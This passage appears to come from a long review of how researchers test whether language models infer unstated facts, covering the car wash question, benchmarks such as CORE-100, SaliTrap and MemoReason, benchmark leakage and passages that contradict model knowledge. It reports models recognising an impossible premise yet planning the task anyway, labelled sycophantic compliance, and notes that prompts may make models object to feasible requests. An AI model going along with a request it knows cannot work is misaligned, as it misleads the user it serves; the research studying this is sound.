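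In the May study, Qwen3-32B graded all the answers. The prompts made models mention the constraint more often, and the grader might have treated the mention as part of the answer. Human raters had not yet checked the scenarios, so the grader may not be the only cause of the larger figures. The paper also lists an impossible accuracy of −0.02 for one setting in which Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned before answering, which is another reason to distrust those figures. The July results are more reliable because a program read the models' choices directly.

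### Two options, familiar questions and newer models

CORE-100 makes a model choose between two actions. A person asking for advice would usually get a longer answer, which might say to walk if they're buying a gift card and drive if they're getting the car washed. A forced choice can't show whether a model would say that the answer depends on the errand. It may also help the model, because the option "drive" is a cue that the car matters.

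The scenarios are all in English, and Claude drafted them, though the final set was selected using human ratings. A model might also pass a pair without working out what the errand requires, because "gift card" and "priced" may be more strongly associated with walking into a shop than "washed" and "fitted" are.

The models were the versions available in July 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But the car wash question is no longer a good way to find out. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says the question has stopped working because models have learned the answer from the internet. That can't be true of all of them, since 22 of the 35 models in the undated poll in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* still chose walking. Even so, a correct answer to a well-known question is weak evidence that a model made the inference.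 A paired question partly guards against this, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would also answer "drive" when asked about picking up the gift card.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests somewhat newer models. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, consists of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as lighting a lighter 50 meters under water, and includes numbers that might lead a model to calculate. The model has to point out the problem and not produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this 54.8% of the time, up from 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did it 45.5% of the time, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4.

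DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, scored only 14.4%. The two results are compatible because on SaliTrap a model has to raise the problem without being offered the right answer as an option, and Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests that a strong model had failed. The low scores therefore don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

SaliTrap also has no matching requests that would work. A model that habitually flagged problems could score well on it and still object to someone using a lighter on dry land.

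## When a model overlooks an unstated fact, does it lack the knowledge?

A model that recommends walking to the car wash may have gone wrong in one of three ways. It may never have learned that a car has to be at the car wash to get washed. It may have learned this but not recalled it when it answered. Or it may have recalled it, and even written it down, and still recommended walking. More training could supply a missing fact, while a reminder in the prompt should be enough for a model that only failed to recall it.

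Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking for the fact on its own, hinting at it, or stating it. For the car wash, they could ask what has to be there for a car to get washed, tell the model to check what the errand requires, or add to the question that the car has to be there. If only one thing has gone wrong, the results should look like this:

| Explanation | Asked for the fact alone | Hint added | Fact stated |
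|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| It learned the fact but did not recall it | Right | Right | Right |
| It recalled the fact but did not apply it | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Real results are harder to interpret. The question "Does the car have to be at the car wash?" nearly gives away the answer, so a "yes" shows at most that the model recognises the fact. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, because it might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently. And a hint may make a model more careful about applying what it has already recalled.

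*BrainBench* attributes errors like the car wash one to models failing to use knowledge they already have. That is plausible, but wrong answers alone can't establish it. On CORE-100, the benchmark of closely matched pairs, Li and colleagues stated the missing constraint. Compared with adding a neutral clause, this raised accuracy by 12 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, about as much as either could gain. Both models could therefore apply the constraint when it was stated, so their errors came from not knowing it or not recalling it.

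### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. One of the 2,150 is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears, and had it either continue the text or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. For Oasis, two would ask where the band first played and two would ask which band first played at the Boardwalk.

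If $g(q)$ is the share of a model's gradable responses to question $q$ that are correct, the two definitions are

$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in E, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q,$$

where $E$ contains the two tests with the article and $Q$ the four questions without it.

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages but could recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-viewed pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

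Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored. A question such as where Oasis first played requires no inference, so Calderon and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model find the fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) provides similar evidence. Models that had given a wrong answer could often complete the right one after seeing its first token, although the first token of a name also rules out most other names.

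Part of the gap between stored and known facts comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once and as unknown if it fails once. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would fail at least one of the four for 28% of the facts. But the definitions don't explain why the gap is so much larger for rare facts.

These are also encyclopedia facts, and the questions ask for them directly. To answer the car wash question, a model has to recall what a car wash needs without being asked.

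### Impossible requests hidden among numbers

SaliTrap, the benchmark of 1,145 requests that can't work, tests this kind of recall. In one request, someone wants to move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, 8 kilograms at a time, and asks how many trips it will take, what they will cost and how to schedule the workers, but the sand would run out of the funnel. In another, a shopper wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain six numbers on average. Models did worse on requests with more numbers, though these may also be harder for other reasons.

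Wu and colleagues had a language model give each response one of five labels. For the sand, they would work like this:

| Label | What the response does |
|---|---|
| Strict pass | Points out at once that the sand will run out, and gives no plan |
| Sycophantic compliance | Points this out early but plans the trips anyway |
| CoT hijacked | Starts on the calculation and mentions the problem only later |
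| Hard fail | Plans the trips without mentioning the problem |
| Refusal | Declines without showing any understanding of the problem |

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Only a strict pass counts as avoiding the trap, and even the best of the 12 models did so only slightly more than half the time.

Wu and colleagues label a response "sycophantic compliance" when the model recalled a fact but didn't apply it. This label fits 44.0% of GLM-5.1's responses and 13.5% of Claude Opus 4.7's. They also report that GLM-5.1 went ahead 86.2% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure excludes the strict passes, in which the model also recognised the trap. Among all responses that raised the problem early, GLM-5.1 went ahead in 62% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 20%.

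Going ahead with a request is not always a mistake. A helpful person might say that the funnel won't work but that 38 trips would be enough with a bucket. Under the grading instructions, this answer would probably count as compliance because it includes a plan. In another request, a student who has failed an exam plans to start studying in two days to raise the old score and lists the fee for a retake among the costs. A model's plan for the retake may simply reflect a charitable reading of the request.

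### Asking the models again

To find out whether the models had the necessary knowledge, Wu and colleagues took every response from four models that they had labelled sycophantic compliance and asked again in three ways. The soft hint warned that the task might contain an impossible premise and told the model to assess this first. The explicit version announced that the request was a trap and told the model to find the impossible premise. The isolated question dropped the scenario and asked only whether a one-sentence statement about the premise was true. These are the shares of responses that became strict passes:

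| Model | Soft hint | Trap announced | Isolated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the way a task is framed suppresses knowledge the models already have. But their experiment included only responses in which the model had already pointed out the problem, so it could hardly have found that the models lacked the knowledge. The researchers did not retest hard fails, the responses most likely to reveal missing knowledge. By their published rates, the retested responses make up about 61% of GLM-5.1's failures but only 21% of DeepSeek R1's.

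Two of the three conditions also reveal much of the answer. In one, the model is told that there is an impossibility to find. The other, the isolated question, may even contain the missing fact, because the statement it uses describes the impossibility. If that statement says that a slotted spoon cannot hold water, a model that agrees with everything will pass. The soft hint is a better test, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 recovered only 60.1% of its cases. The experiment also had no condition that repeated the original request unchanged, so it doesn't show how many responses would have improved by chance.

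Better evidence for stored knowledge comes from a second experiment, which covered the whole benchmark, including the hard fails. It added a general instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the basic requirements of the task:

| Model | Strict passes | Hard fails |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 25.9% → 57.4% | 27.1% → 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.4% → 42.5% | 43.0% → 5.0% |

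The instruction doesn't mention funnels or sand, and a strict pass requires a sound explanation of what is wrong, so a model can't earn one just by objecting to everything. The extra passes are good evidence that these two models had many of the necessary facts but had not recalled or applied them without the instruction. Recall was not the only difficulty, because even with the instruction, about 42% of GLM-5.1's responses were neither strict passes nor hard fails. In most of these, it presumably mentioned the problem but made a plan anyway.

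The way the researchers built SaliTrap makes it hard to say how often models lack such knowledge in general. They kept requests that a strong model had failed and had the ones it passed rewritten to hide the problem better. The rewritten requests in the benchmark are likely to involve facts that the model knew, in wording that keeps it from using them. The benchmark therefore favours failures caused by wording over those caused by missing knowledge.

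### Would the same hint spoil a sensible request?

Every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so the benchmark can't show whether telling a model to check requirements would also make it object to feasible requests, such as carrying sand in a bucket.

Similar prompts rarely helped on CORE-100, which can reveal that kind of harm. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the conditions necessary for the goal, its accuracy rose by only 0.4 points where the constraint applied, and it acted on the constraint 4.9 points more often where it didn't apply.

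The two benchmarks are consistent. GPT-5.4 seldom missed a constraint on CORE-100 even without a reminder, so adding one could improve little. Models failed most requests on SaliTrap, where a reminder could help a great deal. The same reminder could do harm in ordinary use, where most requests are possible.

### Looking for the constraint inside a model

In the study from May 2026, whose behavioural results are less reliable, Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, for each of two open models. The probe used the numbers the model computes by the end of a prompt to predict whether the constraint applied. In scenarios it had not trained on, it was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

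The paper takes this as proof that the models know the constraint. But prompts with and without the constraint differ in wording, and the probe may have detected that difference instead. Prompts without it might, for instance, mention small or light objects more often. High accuracy shows that the model's numbers differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model has inferred why the car must be there.

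The researchers then copied the numbers from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by nearly 600 on average and had little effect on prompts where the constraint didn't apply. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. Because the copied numbers came from a prompt that stated the constraint, the Qwen3-14B result shows that the model can use the constraint once it has it, but not that the model had already inferred it from the prompt that left it unstated. The GPT-OSS-20B result is also hard to interpret, because the researchers copied numbers at only one layer, and the constraint might take effect elsewhere.

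### Making the model state the task

Two small studies of the car wash question tested what a prompt must contain for a model to recall the car. In the first, Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0 to 17 correct answers in 20 attempts by telling it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result.

The prompt added no facts about cars. How the model described the task seems to have made the difference. All 17 correct responses described it mainly as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones centred on the person. Details about the user's car had helped much less, which suggests that the model could supply the missing requirement itself but usually didn't unless the prompt made it spell out the goal.

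When the model answered wrongly, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. The model corrected itself after 19 of its 20 wrong answers to the plain question. But this follow-up nearly states the requirement that the car be at the car wash, so the corrections don't show that the model could have recalled it unaided, only that it could apply it. In about a tenth of all wrong first answers, the model mentioned the requirement and still recommended walking. One response said the user could drive the car through the wash bay on arriving.

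The improvement did not survive in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four steps into the prompt of an interview-coaching app, which has more than 60 lines, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| The four steps in a short prompt | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 |
| The four steps in the app's prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
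| The four steps in the app's prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which may push the model to answer before working through the steps. In one response from a separate trial, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the steps and recommended driving because the car had to be there.

That explanation fits only some of the main results. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there. If the model had answered too early and then reasoned well, some of them should have. With the second profile, seven responses mentioned it, but only two of those recommended driving. The other five look more like what Jo describes. The app's prompt also tells the model to act as a candidate in a job interview and answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps.

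Jo didn't test the long prompt with the suspect instructions removed. The second study also left out the plain question, so we can't tell how much the four steps helped Sonnet 4.6. Neither study included an errand that doesn't need the car.

### What written reasoning adds and what it takes away

Prompts like these work partly by making a model write more before it answers. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of written reasoning on a wider range of questions by giving models each question twice, once requiring an immediate choice and once letting them reason first.

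Reasoning raised accuracy on WinoGrande, the large collection of pronoun-style questions, by 11 points for Gemma 4 31B and 22 points for Qwen3.8-27B. In one case, the reasoning spelled out that people eat cereal and drink shakes, which the sentence had left unstated.

Reasoning lowered accuracy on questions about whether one statement follows from another or whether a text supports a claim. Gemma's accuracy on 954 such questions fell from 80.8% to 76.7%, because reasoning corrected 29 wrong answers but made 68 right ones wrong. The largest losses that Chen and colleagues report were on CommitmentBank, a set of short texts used to test whether a model can tell if a speaker is committed to a claim. Accuracy there fell 7 points for Gemma and 20 for Qwen3.8-27B.

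After reasoning, the models began to read hedges and reported speech too literally. People accept that somebody who "seemed tongue-tied" couldn't speak, and that something was three hours long if the narrator "had been told" so, but the models tended to answer that the text left these questions open.

The official answers record what people conclude from a text, which is routinely more than the text strictly proves. Rosa's story, for example, doesn't strictly prove that the soup burned. By strict logic the models are right, because a person can seem tongue-tied and still be able to speak, and the narrator may have been told wrong.

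## Did the answer come from the passage or from memory?

Many reading benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia, and language models train on Wikipedia too. A model may therefore know the answer to a question before it sees the passage. Take this example:

> In 1953, Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay became the first climbers known to have reached the top of Mount Everest, which is 8,849 metres above sea level. They stayed there for about 15 minutes.

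Suppose the question is whether thin air was a danger to the climbers at the top. The passage doesn't mention air, but a reader can infer the answer from the height, because air gets thinner with altitude. A model could also answer "yes" without using the passage, because many other texts mention thin air and Everest together.

Researchers have three ways to tell reading from memory. They can withhold the passage, use a text about something the model can't have learned about, or change the passage so that it contradicts what the model knows:

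| Version | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The passage and the question | Yes |
| No passage | Only the question about Hillary and Tenzing | Yes, from memory |
| Invented | Dorva Kelm and Anso Pirrit climb Mount Tavrin, which is 8,700 metres high | Yes |
| Contradicting | Hillary and Tenzing climb Everest, which is 849 metres high | No |

### Taking the passage away

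*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions from HotpotQA and two similar benchmarks without the documents that contain the answers. GPT-4o still got 41% of the HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 69% with the documents. On 2WikiMQA, the figures were 35% and 72%. Its lowest score without them was 27%, on MuSiQue, perhaps because that benchmark's questions were designed to depend more closely on the documents.

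Fang and colleagues take these scores as a sign that models have memorised parts of the benchmarks. That may be true, but a model can also know a fact from Wikipedia without having seen the question. Because GPT-4o could answer 41% of the questions without the documents, a correct answer to those questions is no evidence that it read the documents when it had them. It may still have read them.

Some benchmark makers now use this test as a filter. For *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long texts, the researchers had GPT-5.1 and two other models try all 1,604 questions without the texts, then discarded the 190 (11.8%) that at least two models got right. They told the models to abstain unless confident, so the filter probably missed some questions the models could have guessed.

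Removing the passage isn't a useful test for every question. *SpecRead* (2026) tests whether models understand hardware specifications. A small model, Ministral-3B, answered 22 of 60 questions correctly with the text and 3 without it. But some of the questions ask the model to find a contradiction that the researchers planted in the text, which nobody could do without seeing it, so a low score on those doesn't show what the model had memorised. Even when a question requires the passage, a model may be able to answer it by matching words, as with SQuAD.

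### Leaked questions

A model may have memorised the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models for this. Base models have completed the main stage of training but not the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote other questions from the same test, with their options and correct answers, although none of these were in its input.

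ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Reading questions had leaked much less. The four models reproduced between 1.9% and 3.3% of DROP, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and none of HellaSwag or Physical IQA. They reproduced 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, but this may not be a leak, because its sentences come in pairs and a model can produce one by changing a word in the other.

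The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

This penalty is too severe for the resulting score to serve as an estimate of ability. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, so it could score at most 14.6% under the new rule. It scored 14.2%, which means it got about 97% of the remaining questions right, nearly the same as its original score of 98.6%. Either it could have done well without the leak, or it had also memorised questions that it didn't write out.

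### Recent texts and invented ones

A model can't have memorised a text that someone wrote after its training ended, but this protection lasts only until the next model comes out. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a little over two years of weekly news quizzes without any articles. It did better on older news, and its accuracy fell sharply for events after about March 2023. Its accuracy on those later events was still above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some of the options.

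Invented texts stay useful as tests for longer. Glockner and colleagues had GPT-4o write 15 fictional news stories, each with ten events, and checked the names against Wikipedia. To keep the model from retelling a real scandal under new names, they had it propose several incompatible next events at each step and picked one at random. The stories still follow physical laws and common sense.

GPT-4 Turbo then answered a sample of the multiple-choice questions, each with four options, without seeing the articles. It scored 24.4% on questions about how much time had passed, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but 53.6% on questions that combine two facts. The researchers found nothing in the wording that obviously gave the answers away. They suspect that GPT-4 Turbo could identify the option GPT-4o was likely to have written as the correct answer. Questions about an invented text therefore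 also need to be tested without the passage.

Some reading errors are easier to see when a model can't answer from memory. For *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) wrote sentences about a made-up people called the Zogloxians. When a sentence said that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights, GPT-4 and the other models of the time could nearly always report what they fought for. But when the sentence only described what the Zogloxians would have done in a more progressive society, models often still answered "women's rights", though the text doesn't say that they fought for anything. The models made many more mistakes with "if" and "might have" than with a plain "did not".

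In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a familiar subject helps newer models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions, and 15 people checked them and corrected almost half. The researchers then made ten invented versions of every text, with new names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the versions coherent, so if a text reported fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up.

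All nine models did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. The drop looks small, but its error rate rose by more than three quarters:

$$\frac{100 - 92.30}{100 - 95.67} = 1.78$$

It isn't clear why. Models may be able to use helpful background knowledge when the subject is familiar. This would fit Claude's results on questions whose answers differed between the versions. It lost 9.6 points when the answer required an inference and only 3.1 when the text stated it. But GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points even on stated answers, so unfamiliar names may also be harder to keep track of.

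Tighidet and colleagues also checked whether models were recalling the real answer instead of reading. When models answered a reasoning question about an invented text incorrectly, their answer matched the one that was correct for the real text only 1 to 3% of the time. The researchers conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. That seems right for the invented texts. But a text about an unknown space programme is unlikely to make a model recall Apollo, so models could still be answering the questions about the real texts from memory.

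### Passages that contradict what a model knows

If the passage and the model's memory lead to different answers, the model's answer shows which one it used. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by entity substitution, which means replacing a name, date or number throughout a passage. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War.

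They used only questions that a model had answered correctly before the change. If $p_o$ is how often it still gave the original answer and $p_s$ how often it gave the substitute, the memorisation ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}.$$

A model that answers "Germany" 20% of the time and "Taiwan" 50% of the time has a ratio of 0.29. The ratio excludes the other 30% of its answers, which are neither, so it can look good even when the change badly disrupts the model's answers.

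The models were versions of T5 that the researchers had trained on similar questions. On questions from training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion parameters). Adding altered passages to the training data nearly eliminated the problem. For new questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%.

Some of the altered passages made little sense, such as one in which New Amsterdam defeated the Bay of Pigs invasion. People marked the intended answer 82% of the time in a sample of altered passages, compared with 91% for the originals.

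Søgaard (2021), in *Locke's Holiday*, used much simpler passages:

> Washington is a number. Boston is a city.

When asked what Washington is, older reading models answered "a city". Søgaard compares this to belief bias, people's tendency to judge a statement by what they already believe rather than by its logic. He wrote 20 such items, and three people answered all of them correctly. A program then replaced the nouns to create Auto-Locke, a benchmark of 11,699 items with passages such as "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn."

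| Model | Exact answers on SQuAD 2.0 | Exact answers on Auto-Locke |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.2% | 15.9% |
| ELMo-BiDAF | 59.3% | 30.4% |
| NAQANet | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| TransformerQA | 86.5% | 26.7% |

The two models with the best SQuAD scores did worse on Auto-Locke than ELMo-BiDAF, an older and simpler model. Søgaard suggests that stronger language models may be more prone to belief bias. Four models are too few to establish this, and BiDAF did badly on both tests. TransformerQA also scores higher than ELMo-BiDAF, 39.0 to 34.6, if partly correct answers count. Still, the table shows that a high SQuAD score doesn't guarantee that a model will read two short sentences correctly.

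The cause is less certain. Søgaard blames the conflict with common beliefs, and he showed that similar words in the passage explain only a few of NAQANet's errors. But he had no comparison set of equally short, true passages, so some of the errors may come from the odd style or from grammar such as "Texas is here, Houston in that direction".

Newer models have a similar weakness in logic problems. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports that 11 language models averaged 72% when the premises agreed with their prior knowledge and 58% when they didn't.

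Models now rarely answer from memory when they only have to repeat a changed fact from the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. A model may not have known the real director of an obscure film, in which case its memory didn't conflict with the text. But on the best-known third of the subjects, four of the five models tested still followed the text at least 94% of the time.

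The models kept their own answers more often when they had already stated them. When Claude first gave its own answer and then read that a new source gave a different one, it switched 85.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 switched 84.0%. They were more likely to keep their answer when the subject was well known.

Jeripity Venkata also tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed. He argues that the models Longpre and colleagues tested tended to answer from memory because swapping a word had left the passages incoherent. As evidence, he cites another study in which models followed fluently rewritten passages about 96% of the time. His explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and his own experiment didn't vary how coherent the text was.

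Following a false sentence is still weak evidence of comprehension, since matching words is enough to find the director's name.

### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

Understanding a text requires background knowledge, so a test that made all of a model's stored knowledge useless would no longer measure understanding. For example, if a researcher wrote that Dorva Kelm climbed a tavrin 40 lanks high and asked whether the air was thin at the top, neither memory nor comprehension would help a model answer, because nobody knows how long a lank is.

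A good test therefore prevents the model from relying on facts about the particular case, but still lets it use the general knowledge needed to reason about it. The invented Mount Tavrin does this because the mountain isn't in the model's training data, but general facts about metres and air are. The 849-metre Everest is a harder test because the model has to set aside Everest's real height while still using the fact that air is thin only at great heights. A model that answers from memory will say "yes", and one that only copies from the passage will find no answer there. The test must also include the original passage, because otherwise a model that always answers "no" would pass.

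In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) call these two requirements contextual override and selective retrieval. They ask, for example, which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. A model has to override the fact that Paris is in France but still retrieve the fact that the tower is in Paris.

They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about causes, for which guessing gives 50%:

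| What the premise does | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds a new one | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |

These scores are far lower than those for repeating a director's name, which suggests that reasoning from a changed fact is much harder for models than reporting it. But the low scores are partly due to ambiguous questions. The intended answer about cacti is "yes", because cacti grow in deserts. The question doesn't make clear which facts about rain still hold, though, so a sensible reader might answer "no" because too much rain is bad for cacti.

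The Everest question avoids most of this trouble, since a mountain's height can change without affecting how air behaves. The edit should also leave the rest of the passage believable. Fang and colleagues rewrote the key evidence in their benchmarks to contradict what models had learned, in one case changing "Dubai" to "Mars". Scores fell by as much as 30% on HotpotQA, but fell less when the rewriting program picked a random alternative answer. Part of the larger drop may have come from models rejecting claims that no sensible reader would accept.

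Tighidet and colleagues found another sign that models have difficulty with a mix of old and new facts. As they replaced more of the names and numbers in a text, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A wholly invented text has no familiar facts for the changed ones to contradict.

### What should a reader do when the text is wrong?

A person who read that Everest is 849 metres high would suspect that a digit was missing. If the question is what follows from the passage, the right answer is that thin air was no danger. But somebody planning a climb needs to know that thin air on Everest is dangerous. If the purpose of the question is unclear, the best answer is that the air would be fine at 849 metres, but Everest is actually about ten times as high. A test that accepts only "no" should therefore include an instruction to rely on the passage.

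*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested whether models can adapt to instructions to answer from their own knowledge or only from a passage. GPT-5.2 had trouble with both. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% with an implausible passage that contradicted it, and 33.7% with a plausible one that contradicted it. When it had to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on those that agreed with its knowledge.

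Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions. The five models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, so some models are much better than others at setting a text aside on request.

Answering from memory instead of the passage can even be reasonable. Longpre and colleagues also made nonsensical substitutions, such as replacing Saint Peter with the United Nations as guardian of the gates of heaven. On familiar questions, the memorisation ratio was at least 83% when they replaced a number or date with a name. They point out that a model may be right not to rely on such a passage, though they would count answering from memory as a failure if the substitute were plausible.

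A passage that contradicts the facts can also mislead a grader. Sun and colleagues describe a passage claiming that people can treat toothache at home, with motor oil among the remedies. A model was asked whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer was "yes". The model repeated the passage's claims, including the one about motor oil, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 such answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), partly because it graded some answers against its own knowledge instead of the passage.

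## Can a model state what a text implies, and who decides what is right?

A question about a passage, such as why Rosa ordered a pizza, also hints at which detail needs explaining. Researchers can remove the hint by having a model list everything the text implies, but then they have to decide what a good list contains.

People's lists of a thing's properties are an imperfect guide, because people leave out the obvious. In the data that Weir and colleagues used, 27 people completed "a bear has" with "fur" and 15 with "claws". Hardly anyone describing a dog would mention that it is larger than a pencil, though everyone could confirm it.

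### Deciding first what a reader should know

*To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* (Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues, 2020) argues that the makers of reading tests should first set out what a reader of the text needs to know and then test all of it. Instead, they look for questions that are hard for models. Question writers also prefer questions that interest people, so they rarely ask whether Rosa was in the kitchen while it filled with smoke.

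For stories, Dunietz and colleagues propose a "template of understanding" with four kinds of question, based on psychologists' work on situation models. Applied to Rosa's story, it would produce entries like these:

| Kind | What it covers | Sample entries |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Where people and things are throughout the story | The soup stays on the stove. Rosa leaves the kitchen and returns. |
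| Time | The order of events and how long each state lasts | The soup burns during the phone call. The window is shut until Rosa comes back. |
| Cause | How events and states lead to others | The soup burned instead of just getting warm because nobody turned the stove down. |
| Motive | The beliefs, wishes and feelings behind an action | Rosa ordered a pizza instead of eating the soup because she still wanted dinner and burned soup tastes bad. |

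A "why" question has many acceptable answers, so the template treats each question as a contrast, such as why Rosa opened the window instead of leaving it shut. The answer compares what follows from each choice. The smoke leaves if she opens the window and stays if she doesn't, and Rosa would rather it left. Each step then needs its own explanation, until the explanations reach general facts, such as that people dislike breathing smoke.

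Five annotators tried this on 12 stories. They mostly gave the same causes and relied on the same general facts, but they differed over which unstated events to include and sometimes omitted facts that seemed self-evident. Dunietz and colleagues suggest merging the lists and weighting each item by how many annotators mentioned it. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but it could give little weight to the obvious facts the template is supposed to capture.

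They also wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from RACE, the set of school exam questions. They sorted the questions into 98 groups, and the questions in each group asked for the same information in different ways. XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored about 82% on RACE's own questions but only 37% on these, compared with 15% for guessing. It got every question right in 20% of the groups. Two people averaged 96% on single questions and 93% on whole groups. Because the test used only two stories and an old model, it is better evidence about RACE than about today's language models.

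The newer evidence covers only parts of the template. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (2025) found that larger models reasoned about causes in stories more like people do, but less robustly. *NarraBench* (2025), a survey of story benchmarks, reports that most still use questions with one fixed answer.

Gardner and colleagues prefer a standard close to Burges's ideal, in which a reader shows understanding by correctly answering arbitrary questions. They argue that any fixed scheme for recording meaning loses some of it. The template leaves out a story's message, for example, and Dunietz and colleagues present it only as a minimum. But a template at least lets others see what a test has missed.

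### Two models' lists for 30 sentences

In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini list what 30 sentences state and imply. Half the sentences came from Social IQA and half from COPA, a set of short sentences about causes and effects. Each item had a subject, a relation and an object, such as "soup – is – burned". The models listed as many implications as they could, then reviewed them and discarded any that seemed unsupported.

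The judges were 205 students for Social IQA and 75 paid workers for COPA. They could reject items and add missing ones:

| Sentences | Model | Items on the list (median) | Items people added (median) | Items that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA | Mistral Large 2 | 9 | 13 | 3.3% |
| Social IQA | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 16 | 4.8% |
| COPA | Mistral Large 2 | 12 | 16 | 14.1% |
| COPA | GPT-4o mini | 5 | 6 | 5.8% |

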